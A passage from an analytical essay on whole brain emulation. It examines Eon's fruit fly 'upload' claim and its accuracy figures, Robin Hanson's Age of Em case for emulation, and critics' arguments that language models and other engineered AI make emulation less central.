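3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands for the body, such as turning or walking forward.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

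A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's team picked a handful whose roles biologists already knew. Two of them steer, one sets forward speed, and others start grooming. A neuron called MN9 starts feeding. The team also set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body.

Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs. Their developers had already trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon compares the brain model's output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which are enough to predict much of the car's motion without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means that the walking, the most lifelike part of the video, comes from the controllers. The system also models the fly's vision, but Eon calls that model's activity somewhat "decorative" because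 it hardly affects behaviour.

Accounts of the fly model differ on how many neurons it has. The launch announcement gave more than 125,000, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, while Eon's technical post gives about 140,000. Shiu and colleagues' paper reports 127,400. The 140,000 figure matches the finished FlyWire connectome, so the paper probably used an earlier release of the map. All three counts cover the brain but not the nerve cord.

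### Where the 91% comes from

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain the figure. The Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates complained in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon's technical post did not explain it either.

The 91% figure almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, whose lead author is now Eon's head of engineering. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions against experiments on real flies, and 91% were consistent with the results. The model simulated a brain without a body, and it predicted such things as whether activating a certain type of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. The figure does not measure how closely the virtual fly's walking, grooming or foraging resembles a real fly's.

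It also makes the brain model look somewhat better than it is. Of the 164 predictions, 106 came from a single experiment in which the team activated one cell type after another and watched the proboscis. Only 14 of the 106 cell types made it move, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for the other 92, or 87%. The model was right for 101, or 95%. It identified 10 of the 14 cell types that caused movement and wrongly picked one that did not. This is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in Eon's launch text, as quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*. Without this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls from 91% to 84%. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it applies to taste and grooming circuits, which the team chose partly because biologists already understood them well.

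### Could a simple script have made the same video?

A few rules could replace the brain model in Eon's video: groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, otherwise walk towards the food. The body's controllers would turn these commands into much the same movements. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, makes a similar objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a body with built-in walking and grooming can make almost any signal, even a random one, look like fly behaviour. It adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

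In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to adjust the software that linked it to the fly's legs. After training, the worm network could make the fly body walk. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's was, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model does better.

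The sphinx differs slightly from Eon's method, because Eon says it chose its connections between brain and body by hand. But in both cases the skill of walking comes from training outside the connectome, so seeing the fly walk is almost no evidence about the brain model. The choice of behaviour may depend more on the connectome. Shiu's shuffling experiment suggests that the real wiring carries the signal from sugar to feeding, and it presumably does so in Eon's fly too, but the video cannot show this because scripted behaviour would look the same.

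Other work points to a larger role for the wiring. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a virtual fly with the structure of the whole fly connectome and trained it by reinforcement learning. It learned to move with less practice than controllers with other structures. This suggests that the fly's wiring is a useful starting point for controlling a fly's body, but it does not show that the trained network works as a fly's brain does, since training could have produced a different solution. A study of grooming comes closer to testing the biology. Pembe Gizem Özdil, one of its researchers, says in the Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* that it links predictions from a connectome model to the behaviour of real flies.

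### Eon's caveats and its defence

Eon's technical post is much more careful than its headline. It describes the fly as a work in progress combining other people's models, and says the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. Andregg acknowledged from the start that the fly cannot form long-term memories. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had urged the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

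Andregg stood by the claim. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he told The Verge, adding that nobody yet knows how much biology an upload has to capture. He has a point, since the definition of emulation allows different levels of detail. But calling a wiring map with simple neurons a partial upload would erase the distinction between an upload and an ordinary brain model, because the term would also cover Shiu's 2024 model, before it had a body, and many other models in neuroscience.

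An upload is also supposed to be a copy of a particular animal. Eon's fly combines the wiring of one female, a body scanned from another fly and neuron settings from published measurements. Nobody recorded how the female behaved before she died, so nobody can check whether the model behaves as she did. Shiu's suggested term, "embodied model", is more accurate than "upload".

### What an adequate test would demand

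A convincing test would compare the model's neural activity with recordings that the modellers had held back. Flies have an internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. Carboncopies Foundation asks whether a digital fly has the same compass dynamics. Reproducing these dynamics seems feasible, because Shiu and colleagues mention that a similar model has already done so, but Eon's technical post reports no such comparison.

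Experimenters could also **perturb** the brain by silencing the same neurons in the model and in living flies, then comparing the effects. A script has no neurons to silence, so it can't be tested this way. Shiu's model has already done fairly well on this test. In living flies, the team silenced six types of neuron that the model predicted were necessary for a fly to extend its proboscis towards water, and five were. Of five other types that the model predicted were unnecessary, four were unnecessary. A full emulation would need to predict such effects for behaviours across the whole brain, including those that depend on neuropeptides.

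Testing in new situations would make scripted behaviour easier to detect. Eon's simulated fly meets dust and food one at a time. Researchers could present both together, add a bitter taste or an approaching shadow, and compare the fly's choices with those of real flies, both hungry and well fed. They should run the same trials with a shuffled connectome and with a simple script controlling the same body. If either did as well as the real connectome, the body or the task would explain the result, rather than the wiring.

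The hardest requirement is learning. Real flies can learn to avoid an odour that comes with an electric shock, but Eon's fly cannot, because its connections are fixed. A stricter test would check whether a model had kept what a particular animal learned. Researchers could train two flies to avoid different odours, scan both brains, build a model from each scan, and see which odour each model avoids.

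## The argument that emulation would come first or matter most

Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years in AI research, has made the fullest case that emulation will be central. The 1994 essay gave the outline, and the book *The Age of Em* (2016) filled it in ("em" is Hanson's word for an emulation). Sandberg and Bostrom supplied much of the technical support in 2008. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

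1. To copy a brain, engineers need to know how its parts behave but not how the whole produces thought.
2. Scanning, modelling and computing improve through steady engineering.
3. Engineered AI needs insights that nobody can schedule.
4. A working emulation arrives already educated and can replace a human in most jobs.
5. Running an emulation costs less than employing a human.
6. So emulation could come first, and if it did, it would transform the economy.

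The book mostly assumes that emulation comes first and works out the consequences. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes the book as an analysis of the world "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI". The arguments for this assumption come mainly from the earlier works.

### Copying without understanding

Hanson argues from physics that a good enough model of small brain parts must exist. Ordinary physics and chemistry act locally, so a synapse or a cell responds only to what reaches it. Brains also keep working despite small disturbances, so the model need not be perfect. He acknowledges that such a model may be hard to find.

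Sandberg and Bostrom state the condition more exactly as scale separation. The atoms in a laser interact with light in complicated ways, but physicists can predict the beam from a few large-scale quantities. They can't do this for a turbulent fluid, because the smallest eddies keep altering the largest. Emulation is feasible only if brains resemble lasers at some level of detail, such as the synapse, so that engineers can replace everything finer with a simple rule. In some experiments, stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision, which shows that small disturbances can sometimes grow.

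Emulating a brain with less understanding of how it works also takes more computing power. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but a molecular model of a brain would need an enormous computer. A model made of whole brain regions would need much less computing power, but its builders would have to know what each region computes. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a real project to need a broad understanding of low-level processes, and enough understanding of higher-level ones to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

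The small-animal models fit this picture. Shiu's fly model needed no theory of how a fly decides to eat, while the worm still hasn't been emulated, largely because researchers don't know how its parts behave. So the premise is plausible, but learning how the parts behave has been much harder than the comparison with porting software suggests.

Language models don't disprove the premise, but they remove most of the advantage it gave emulation, because emulation is no longer the only known way to produce intelligence without understanding it. Hanson compared copying a mind with designing one from scratch, which seemed to require a theory of intelligence. The developers of language models had no such theory. They chose a network and a training method, and training found billions of numerical settings whose combined workings researchers only partly understand.

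### Is emulation more predictable than AI?

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal that engineers could probably reach by extending existing technology, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success. For emulation, a forecaster could estimate the scanning resolution, storage and computing that each level of detail requires, then project when someone could afford them all. The roadmap also follows the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that people who propose an untested technology should list their untested assumptions and the experiments that could refute them. This is a strength because it makes the roadmap easier to criticise than most writing about future technology.

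Parts of the forecast have worked as intended. Recording from neurons has become much faster and mapping them much cheaper, and a forecaster can extend those trends. Learning to infer a synapse's effect from its structure is a scientific problem with no similar trend to extend, and solving it could take five years or fifty.

The roadmap's list of achievements has the same gap. It begins with an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan and a database, and a project could measure its progress on each as a percentage. It ends with an emulation that can fill a social role, has a mind or continues a person, which Sandberg and Bostrom call poorly understood and hard to define in measurable terms. A team might know that it had scanned 83% of a brain without knowing how far it was from an emulation that could do a person's job.

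Hanson's timeline is a reasonable guess, but it is correspondingly loose. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he says that none of the computers, scans and cell models that emulation needs is good enough yet, but that all probably will be "within roughly a century".

Steady engineering also needs reliable funding. Hanson expected large investments once uploads could work for wages, but that reward comes only at the end, since a partial brain map can't do even part of a job. Companies could sell language models that were still far below human ability and spend the income on better ones. Emulation research has had to rely on grants and a few patient investors.

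### Insights that nobody can schedule

In 1994, Hanson based his claim that AI would be hard on his impression from nine years in the field, and he acknowledged in a footnote that many AI researchers disagreed. In another footnote, he suggested that computers of the time might already have been powerful enough for a slow AI contract lawyer. On this view, the obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the software.

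Hanson describes the personal history behind this view in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short contribution to a magazine survey. In 1983 Hanson was a physics graduate student who read about impressive new AI demonstrations, left the course and moved to Silicon Valley. Human-level AI did not follow. Hanson concluded that such demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950 and that people are bad at judging how much further there is to go. Hanson thinks a better guide is the share of the world's income that pays for AI's contribution, which had long been very small and was rising very slowly. That share is a good test of economic importance but a poor early warning, because employers start paying for an ability only after it exists.

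The argument also has a gap, because an insight that nobody can schedule might still come early. The need for such insights favours emulation only if many are still missing, and language models are strong evidence that fewer were missing than Hanson supposed. Much of their improvement came from training larger networks on more data, which a company can plan and budget for much as it could for the microscopes needed to scan a brain.

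AI now has measures of progress too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of coding task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person takes to do it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a forecasting model that uses this measure to estimate when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The measure covers only some kinds of work, but it is the sort of measure that Sandberg and Bostrom thought AI lacked.

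Forecasts made with such yardsticks still shift. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for that coding milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, Karpathy had never felt so far behind as a programmer. AI progress is hard to predict in detail, but these surprises brought the expected date forward. Nobody can predict emulation much better, and the usual forecast is "this century". The claim that emulation is the more predictable route was fair in 2008 but is now weak.

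### A worker who arrives trained

A copy of an emulation is ready to work at once, while a human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that someone would have to convince a new emulation that it was one, because its last memory would be of being a human about to enter the scanner.

Hanson expected early uploads with crude eyes and fingers to be good at writing novels and doing mathematics, and thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. That ranking has held up quite well, although language models, rather than uploads, were the first to do the writing and programming.

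The premise requires an emulation that keeps a particular person's skills and can form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, from an individual one, which keeps most of a particular brain's memories and skills. Only an individual emulation would start with a lawyer's training. If Schons is right that the first human emulations will combine data from many brains, they may have to learn a profession as people do. An emulated lawyer would also have to form new memories to remember the previous day's negotiations.

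Hanson adds some more ordinary limits. A very fast upload would gain little from its speed while its colleagues worked at human speed. A large family of copies would think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades but might help in contract law, where clients value a uniform reputation. An upload might also go mad or stop learning after a few hundred years of experience, and employers would then return to a backup of its younger self.

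A sufficiently faithful copy of a competent lawyer would still be a competent lawyer. But language models have made this advantage less distinctive, since they also come with a great deal of knowledge, and their owners can run as many copies as the hardware allows.

### How cheap copying lowers wages

Some invented numbers show how far wages could fall if Hanson's contract lawyer kept agreeing to new copies.

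Suppose 1,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and one of them becomes an upload. Each copy of her costs $12,000 a year in hardware, $5,000 in electricity and maintenance, and $3,000 in repayments on the loan that paid for it. She agrees to more copies as long as each can earn at least that $20,000. Suppose also that clients want four times as many lawyers whenever the price halves. At a wage of *w* dollars, the number of lawyers in work is

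*N* = 1,000 × (100,000/*w*)²

At a wage of $50,000 there is work for 4,000 lawyers, and each copy still earns $30,000 more than it costs, so the copying continues. It stops when the wage falls to $20,000, at which point 25,000 lawyers have work. Any human lawyer who needs more than that has left, so nearly all of the 25,000 are copies of one woman. Each earns 80% less than lawyers used to, but the profession's total pay has risen from $100 million to $500 million.

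Whether total pay rises depends on how strongly clients respond to the price. If halving the wage increased the number of lawyers hired by only about 41%, copying would stop at around 2,240 lawyers and their total pay would fall to about $45 million. Hanson expects total wealth to rise, but he is counting the wealth of the whole economy, including property and shares as well as wages.

If the first upload insists on $30,000 because she wants some comforts, an upload who is content with $20,000 will take the work. Lenders would look for people like the second, since their copies are the most likely to repay. Hanson expects this selection, over many rounds of copying, to favour uploads who value life even when it is hard and who spend little on anything that does not make them more productive. If scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing upload, billions of copies of the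 first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job.

Humans could do well in this world if they owned a share of it. Hanson advised readers in 1994 to diversify their savings, and advised governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying. In the book, humans likewise retire on their investments, but this would not help people who have none.

All of this depends on the cost of running a copy. In one calculation, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second. If that much computing cost $12,000 a year, the 10¹⁸ operations a second that the 2008 roadmap gives for a spiking network would cost $12 million a year at the same rate, and the lawyer would not make a copy until computing became about a thousand times cheaper.

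Cheaper machines could also keep emulations out of the labour market, and this is the most serious problem that language models pose for the economic case. If a language model did the same legal work for $2,000 a year, wages for that work would fall towards $2,000, and an emulation costing $20,000 could not compete. Competition would still lower wages as Hanson describes, but the cheapest machine would be a language model instead of an emulation.

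The claim about growth also depends on emulation arriving before the alternatives. Hanson notes that a typical factory takes only a few months to produce as much value as it cost to build. The world economy takes about 15 years to double because factories can't make workers. If they could, it might double every few months, and in the book's main scenario it doubles about once a month. A typical em there runs a thousand times faster than a human, and most ems are short-lived copies made for a single task, so the whole era might last only one or two calendar years. The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. Even if Hanson is right, any machine that could do human work cheaply would have much the same effect.

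### Why emulations might matter even if AI came first

After the book appeared, Hanson published a separate argument that does not depend on emulation arriving before other forms of AI. He claims that a new technology replaces an old one when its average advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies from job to job. Air conditioning replaced fans and thick walls in most buildings in rich, hot places, but wood is still widely used long after the arrival of steel. Because mental work, minds and computer systems all vary enormously, he expects AI to take over jobs gradually and human minds to keep some of them for a long time.

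Computers keep getting faster, while human brains hardly improve. Because this gap affects every job at once, AI might replace humans in almost all of them. Emulation would close the gap by running human minds as software on the same chips that AI uses. Emulated minds would then take over many of the jobs that humans had recently lost to machines.

Hanson argues that the brain's software would still be worth running because it is far better integrated than ordinary programs. Engineers build ordinary programs in separate modules, which makes them smaller and quicker to write, but they decay as people modify them. Hanson thinks that matching the brain on the tasks it does best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. He also thinks it very unlikely that a single team will find a few insights that produce a system better than everything else at nearly all mental work. He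 expects AI gains to arrive piecemeal, from many sources.

The point about hardware is partly right. An em would benefit from faster chips, but it might benefit less than a language model would. The human-sized model that Lu and colleagues built ran far slower than a real brain, mostly because of communication between chips. Companies design language models and chips to suit each other, whereas a brain's wiring evolved for cells that all work at once.

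Language models are stronger evidence against the contrast between integrated brains and modular software. A single trained network can translate a letter, explain a contract and write a program, using what it learned from one subject in another. It may still be less integrated than a brain, but it is much more integrated than the collection of separate tools Hanson had in mind.

The expectation of piecemeal progress has done better, since no single team has taken a permanent lead. It is less clear whether abilities on particular tasks grow gradually or in surges. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years, but presents new research against the idea that progress comes in such surges. Even if the gradual view is correct,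 AI would still eventually take over all the valuable work, so the view helps the case for emulation only if ems arrive before then.

A narrower claim survives, one that doesn't require emulation to be the first or main form of machine intelligence. If emulation becomes cheap, and human minds are still better or more trusted at some kinds of work, emulations could do that work at computer speed and in any quantity. Whether such work will remain is an open question.

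### What the 5% and the 80% were probabilities of

In the book, Hanson expected the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions held, and in at least 5% without that condition. His later argument led him to an unconditional 80% chance that the book would be a useful guide, and he offered to take bets at even odds. The post that gives the 80% figure treats Windows 10 as the current version of Windows, so it was written between 2016 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

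Hanson's 80% refers to what happens after ems become as cheap as the median human worker. He claimed that within the first *D* doublings of the economy after that point, there will be a period when more than *X*% of world income pays for em work, and that his book will be a useful guide to the world during that period. This is different from the chance that emulation comes first. Hanson did not give values for *D* and *X*, but remarked that the scenario would still be pretty relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income.

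So the claim could still count as a success in a world where engineered AI arrived decades before ems and earned most of the income. It gives no date for cheap ems, and settling a bet on it would require a judge to decide what counts as a "useful guide". The rise from 5% to 80% rests largely on the argument about integrated brains and piecemeal AI, which Hanson made before language models had provided much of a test of it.

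### Hanson's view since language models

Hanson's magazine contribution probably dates from 2022 or 2023, since it names the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems making news. In it, he put the median date for human-level AI at about 2150, was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. In *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), a talk at a workshop on emulation, he suggested that the age of ems could begin within the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. Given what AI systems have achieved in 2026, his median of 2150 looks much too late, and his guess that emulation was more likely to come first looks wrong.

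Hanson has not given up the scenario, and presented it again at a Foresight Institute gathering in Puerto Rico under the book's title, *The Age of EM* (2026). Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Robin Hanson* seems to date from 2026, because Hanson calls the book ten years old. In it, Hanson says emulation is "not obviously" the first kind of AI we will get, but still has a "substantial chance" of being the first to reach human level. The only number Hanson gives in that passage is "at least a 1% chance", which Hanson considers enough to justify writing a book about a possible future.

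In the same interview, Hanson has come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the age of ems will arrive later than hoped, but blames culture rather than competition from AI. Hanson argues that hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures have given way to a few very large ones, so there is much less selection between cultures to weed out harmful habits. Hanson expects today's civilisation to peak and decline, and thinks ems will still come eventually, perhaps under whichever civilisation replaces it. Such a decline would slow all technology, but it would probably set emulation back more because, if the 2026 forecasts are roughly right, engineered AI needs only a few more years of progress, while emulation may need most of a century.

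## The argument that uploading is not a key issue

Hanson expected engineers to copy a brain because nobody would know how to design one. Tyler, in an essay that seems to date from around 2010, argued instead that other kinds of intelligent machine would arrive well before emulation became feasible, and that few people would then bother with it, just as few people want aeroplanes with flapping wings. AI's progress since then suggests Tyler was right about the order, though some of the essay's reasons have held up much better than others.

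### Is a brain like a program?

The idea of copying a brain without understanding it relies on a comparison with moving software between machines. Tyler objects that people build an emulator only when most of the complexity lies in the program they want to move. An emulator for an old games console is fairly simple software that can run hundreds of games. In a brain, Tyler argues, most of the complexity comes from the small parts and the environment, because the large-scale structure mostly organises itself out of them. Nearly all the work would therefore go into the emulator. A brain also has no natural split between a program and the machine that runs it.

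Counting information gives a different answer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows about 100 bits to describe each of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits (about 2 petabytes) in total. The human genome, which carries the instructions for building every type of cell, contains about 6 × 10⁹ bits. By this measure, the part that a scan would copy is nearly three million times larger than the part that engineers would have to work out. If much of the brain's complexity comes from the environment, that is a reason to copy the brain, since a scan would capture the results of forty years of experience without anyone having to repeat them.

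But the number of bits is a poor guide to difficulty. The genome is short because chemistry determines what it leaves unspecified, and nobody can yet predict a neuron's behaviour from it. The worm has hardly any "program" to transfer, yet nobody has emulated it, largely because biologists don't understand well how its cells behave. Tyler is probably right that the emulator is the hard part, but once it was built, much of the same neuron model should work for every human brain.

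*Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (Lee, 2011) argues that computers are easy to emulate because people designed them. A chip's designers decide that any voltage above a certain level counts as a 1, so an emulator can ignore the exact voltage. Evolution left no such specification for the brain. The physicist Richard Jones later made a similar objection, quoted in Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems*, that a brain has no clean "digital abstraction layer" and that its basic unit of information processing is the molecule.

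Hanson replies in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) that any signal-processing device has to keep its signals separate from most of what else happens in its material. If the brain didn't do this, a knock on the head would wreck it. People on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the brain's chemical signals can still do most jobs, so an emulation no more accurate than a mildly drugged human would be good enough for work. Hanson also notes that 200,000 people then had artificial ears, which could be built without modeling the ear molecule by molecule.

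This is a good reason to think that a simplified description of a neuron exists, but it does not provide one. Lee also pointed out that ears are a bad example for Hanson. Engineers had known for over a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they designed a device to do the ear's job in a different way rather than scanning an ear and copying it.

The comparison with drugs works better over short periods than long ones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the rules by which synapses change are more sensitive to chemistry than the moment-to-moment firing of neurons is. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts memory storage. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might get through a day's work but drift over the following months, like someone on a long course of medication.

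Lee also argued that knowing all the parts of a system does not make its behaviour computable, and gave protein folding as an example. Lee thought that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most single proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from shapes that biologists had already measured and did not track the atoms as a protein folds, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation. Lee was wrong about protein folding, but this gives Hanson little support, because engineered AI solved the problem without modelling the physics.

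### Nobody built an aeroplane by scanning a bird

Tyler's broader argument comes from the history of engineering. Birds showed that flight was possible, but engineers did not learn to fly by scanning them, and helicopters are not much like birds. Engineers also did not scan kidneys to make water filters or copy a beaver dam to build the Hoover Dam. Tyler concludes that it would be very strange if machine intelligence turned out to be much like human intelligence.

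Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher, had made a sharper version of this argument on a mailing list in November 2007. Hanson's reply (2007), *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, quotes much of it. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had ever been the first to reproduce a useful effect by copying biology at a low level, without understanding how that level produced the effect. He thought history showed that engineers eventually come to understand natural phenomena that once seemed mysterious, and that by the time they can duplicate one, they know enough to work backwards from the result they want. He was not arguing that AI would come soon. Nobody in 1880 could have known when powered flight would arrive, but a sensible person might have guessed that the first flying machine would not have a bird's muscles and tendons.

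Hanson knew of no important biological counterexample and agreed that this "should give us pause". But people often copy complicated things they don't understand when they mainly care about how those things respond to inputs. For example, people port software and record music, and organisations copy each other's procedures. Cars and sonar don't reproduce a complex computation, so Hanson doubted that they were good precedents for the brain.

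Of Hanson's examples, only software can respond to new input, as an emulation would have to. A recording of a pianist, for instance, cannot play a request. But software comes with the kind of specification that Lee says brains lack. The closest biological cases may be those in which people used the organism itself rather than rebuilding it out of something else. Brewers, for example, used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was.

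Suppose someone lists 20 natural abilities that engineers have reproduced, and low-level copying came first in none of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 5%, as the chance that copying will come first in the next case. That is a reasonable starting estimate, but it proves nothing, because the critics chose the list, the cases are not independent, and a brain may differ from a wing in ways that matter. Direct evidence about progress in brain emulation or other approaches to machine intelligence should outweigh it.

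Showing that emulation is hard also doesn't show that other routes are easier. Mandelbaum concludes in *Everything and More* that emulation is at best no more compelling than other routes to superintelligence, but Hanson complains in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that the paper never discusses those routes. Tyler's essay has a similar gap. It treats it as fairly clear that engineering a mind will be simpler than emulating one, but Hanson's worry was that nobody knew what to engineer, and even a simple design could take centuries to discover.

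Language models have largely filled that gap, and they support Yudkowsky's conclusion better than his reasoning. He expected understanding to come before duplication, but developers still only partly understand the language models they built. Hanson was right that people can reproduce complicated behaviour without understanding it, but developers did this by training models on human writing rather than by copying brains. Hanson also saw it as an advantage of emulation that an upload arrives already educated. Tyler came closer when he replied that training takes a long time only for machines that have to learn in the physical world, and that it could go much faster if the training data were on the internet.

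### What half an emulation is worth

Tyler argues that emulation is unlikely to attract funding because it does not work and so has no applications. Hanson accepts something close to the premise. In a debate quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, Yudkowsky described a very sharp threshold in how well an emulation runs as the technology improves, and Hanson replied, "Exactly." Below the threshold, a model of a lawyer's brain produces disordered activity and cannot give legal advice.

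AI has had no such threshold. Banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, when the networks could do little else. Later networks recognised photographs, translated web pages and wrote code, and companies found buyers for each.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters to investors. Suppose they put $1 billion a year into emulation for 20 years, receive nothing along the way and want a return of 10% a year. In billions of dollars, the payoff at the end would have to be

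(1.1²⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 57

If backers thought the project had a one-in-five chance of success, they would need a payoff of about $286 billion. The $20 billion total is not extravagant, since Schons guesses that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions. A project that earned money from its third year could pay for part of its research, and its backers would learn sooner whether to stop.

Unlike the aircraft analogy, this argument can be checked against budgets. djbinder estimates that funding specifically for emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI, a ratio of roughly 10,000 to 1. World Finance's *The race to build a mind* reports that investment in generative AI alone reached $56 billion in 2024, up 92% in a year. It contrasts such sums with the roughly €1 billion that the EU promised the Human Brain Project, a brain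 research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. Meta's deal with a single AI company, Scale, was worth $14.3 billion.

Including related research narrows the funding gap, but not by enough to matter. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli's team, puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That figure seems too low for the whole field and may cover only the parts closest to emulation. The gap in staff is also large, with fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation and thousands employed by a single leading AI company.

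These figures fit Tyler's argument, but they don't show that the lack of a product is the cause. Investors may also stay away because they think emulation is impossible or will take too long. Governments sometimes pay for large projects with nothing to sell, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN. The same summary describes a scenario in which a coalition on that scale spends $10 billion or more on human brain emulation, in about a decade or later. Recent news suggests such funding is less likely, at least in the United States, where The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found deep anxiety among neuroscientists about funding cuts.

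### Would medicine pay for it?

Tyler's claim that brain emulation has "no applications" is too strong. The best reply is that a brain model can be useful long before it can do a job. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, clinicians hope to test neurological and psychiatric treatments on such models more quickly and cheaply than in living subjects. Scientists want to see how perception and memory arise in a circuit they can fully control. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* divides the work into projects costing about $100,000 or more, many of which would produce something other biologists could use. Emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would probably cost a few hundred million dollars.

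But most of these customers don't need a whole brain. Researchers in the Human Brain Project built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures start, and those models treat entire regions as single units. A company testing a sedative would want accurate receptors in a patch of tissue, but would not need the model to preserve anyone's memories. This demand could still help with emulation's worst gap, because drug developers need to know how receptors and ion channels affect a neuron's behaviour, which a wiring map leaves out.

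The market is also small so far. The Transmitter's *How will the field's relationship to industry change over the next decade?* (2025) describes neuroscience as having lagged commercially behind other life sciences, partly because drugs for brain diseases such as Alzheimer's have been hard to develop. Brain-computer interfaces are starting to change this, but they can work without emulation. AI developers might also pay for insights from brain research, but that would mostly help emulation's main competitor.

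Medicine and basic science could plausibly support emulation research at several times its present size. They could support it on the scale of AI only if brain models became a routine part of drug development, which probably requires much better models than anyone has now.

### Who wants a worker with ambitions?

Tyler also doubts that anyone would want a finished emulation. The organisations best placed to build intelligent machines are search companies, hedge funds and intelligence agencies, and in Tyler's view they want something enormous with superhuman abilities. Emulation would give them a controller for a human body, and they would still need to supply the body. Machines have mostly sold by making up for human weaknesses, so Tyler expects the first powerful ones not to compete directly with people. Tyler also says that nobody will buy a robot with human ambitions, such as a toilet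 cleaner that hopes to emigrate to Australia and become a TV star.

However, employers already hire people with ambitions, and they have designed most jobs around human abilities. An emulated bookkeeper could join an office where the software and procedures already suit people. Employers could also be choosy, because if they can make any number of copies, they need to find only one good cleaner who enjoys the work.

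Tyler seems to have underestimated the demand for general, human-like help. Many of today's most popular AI systems take instructions in ordinary language and do tasks that office workers and programmers used to do. But these systems have no career ambitions, and they know more languages and subjects than any one person. Buyers wanted much of what a human worker can do, and they now get it without copying a human.

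The cost of emulation is a more serious problem than its ambition. djbinder estimates that one detailed human emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run. It might think up to five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while the emulation would need several hours and cost roughly a million times as much.

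These figures depend on how much detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. Training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation might also reduce the cost considerably, though djbinder doubts the imitation would stay faithful over months or years. Cheaper chips would help emulations compete with human workers, but not with AI, which runs on the same chips.

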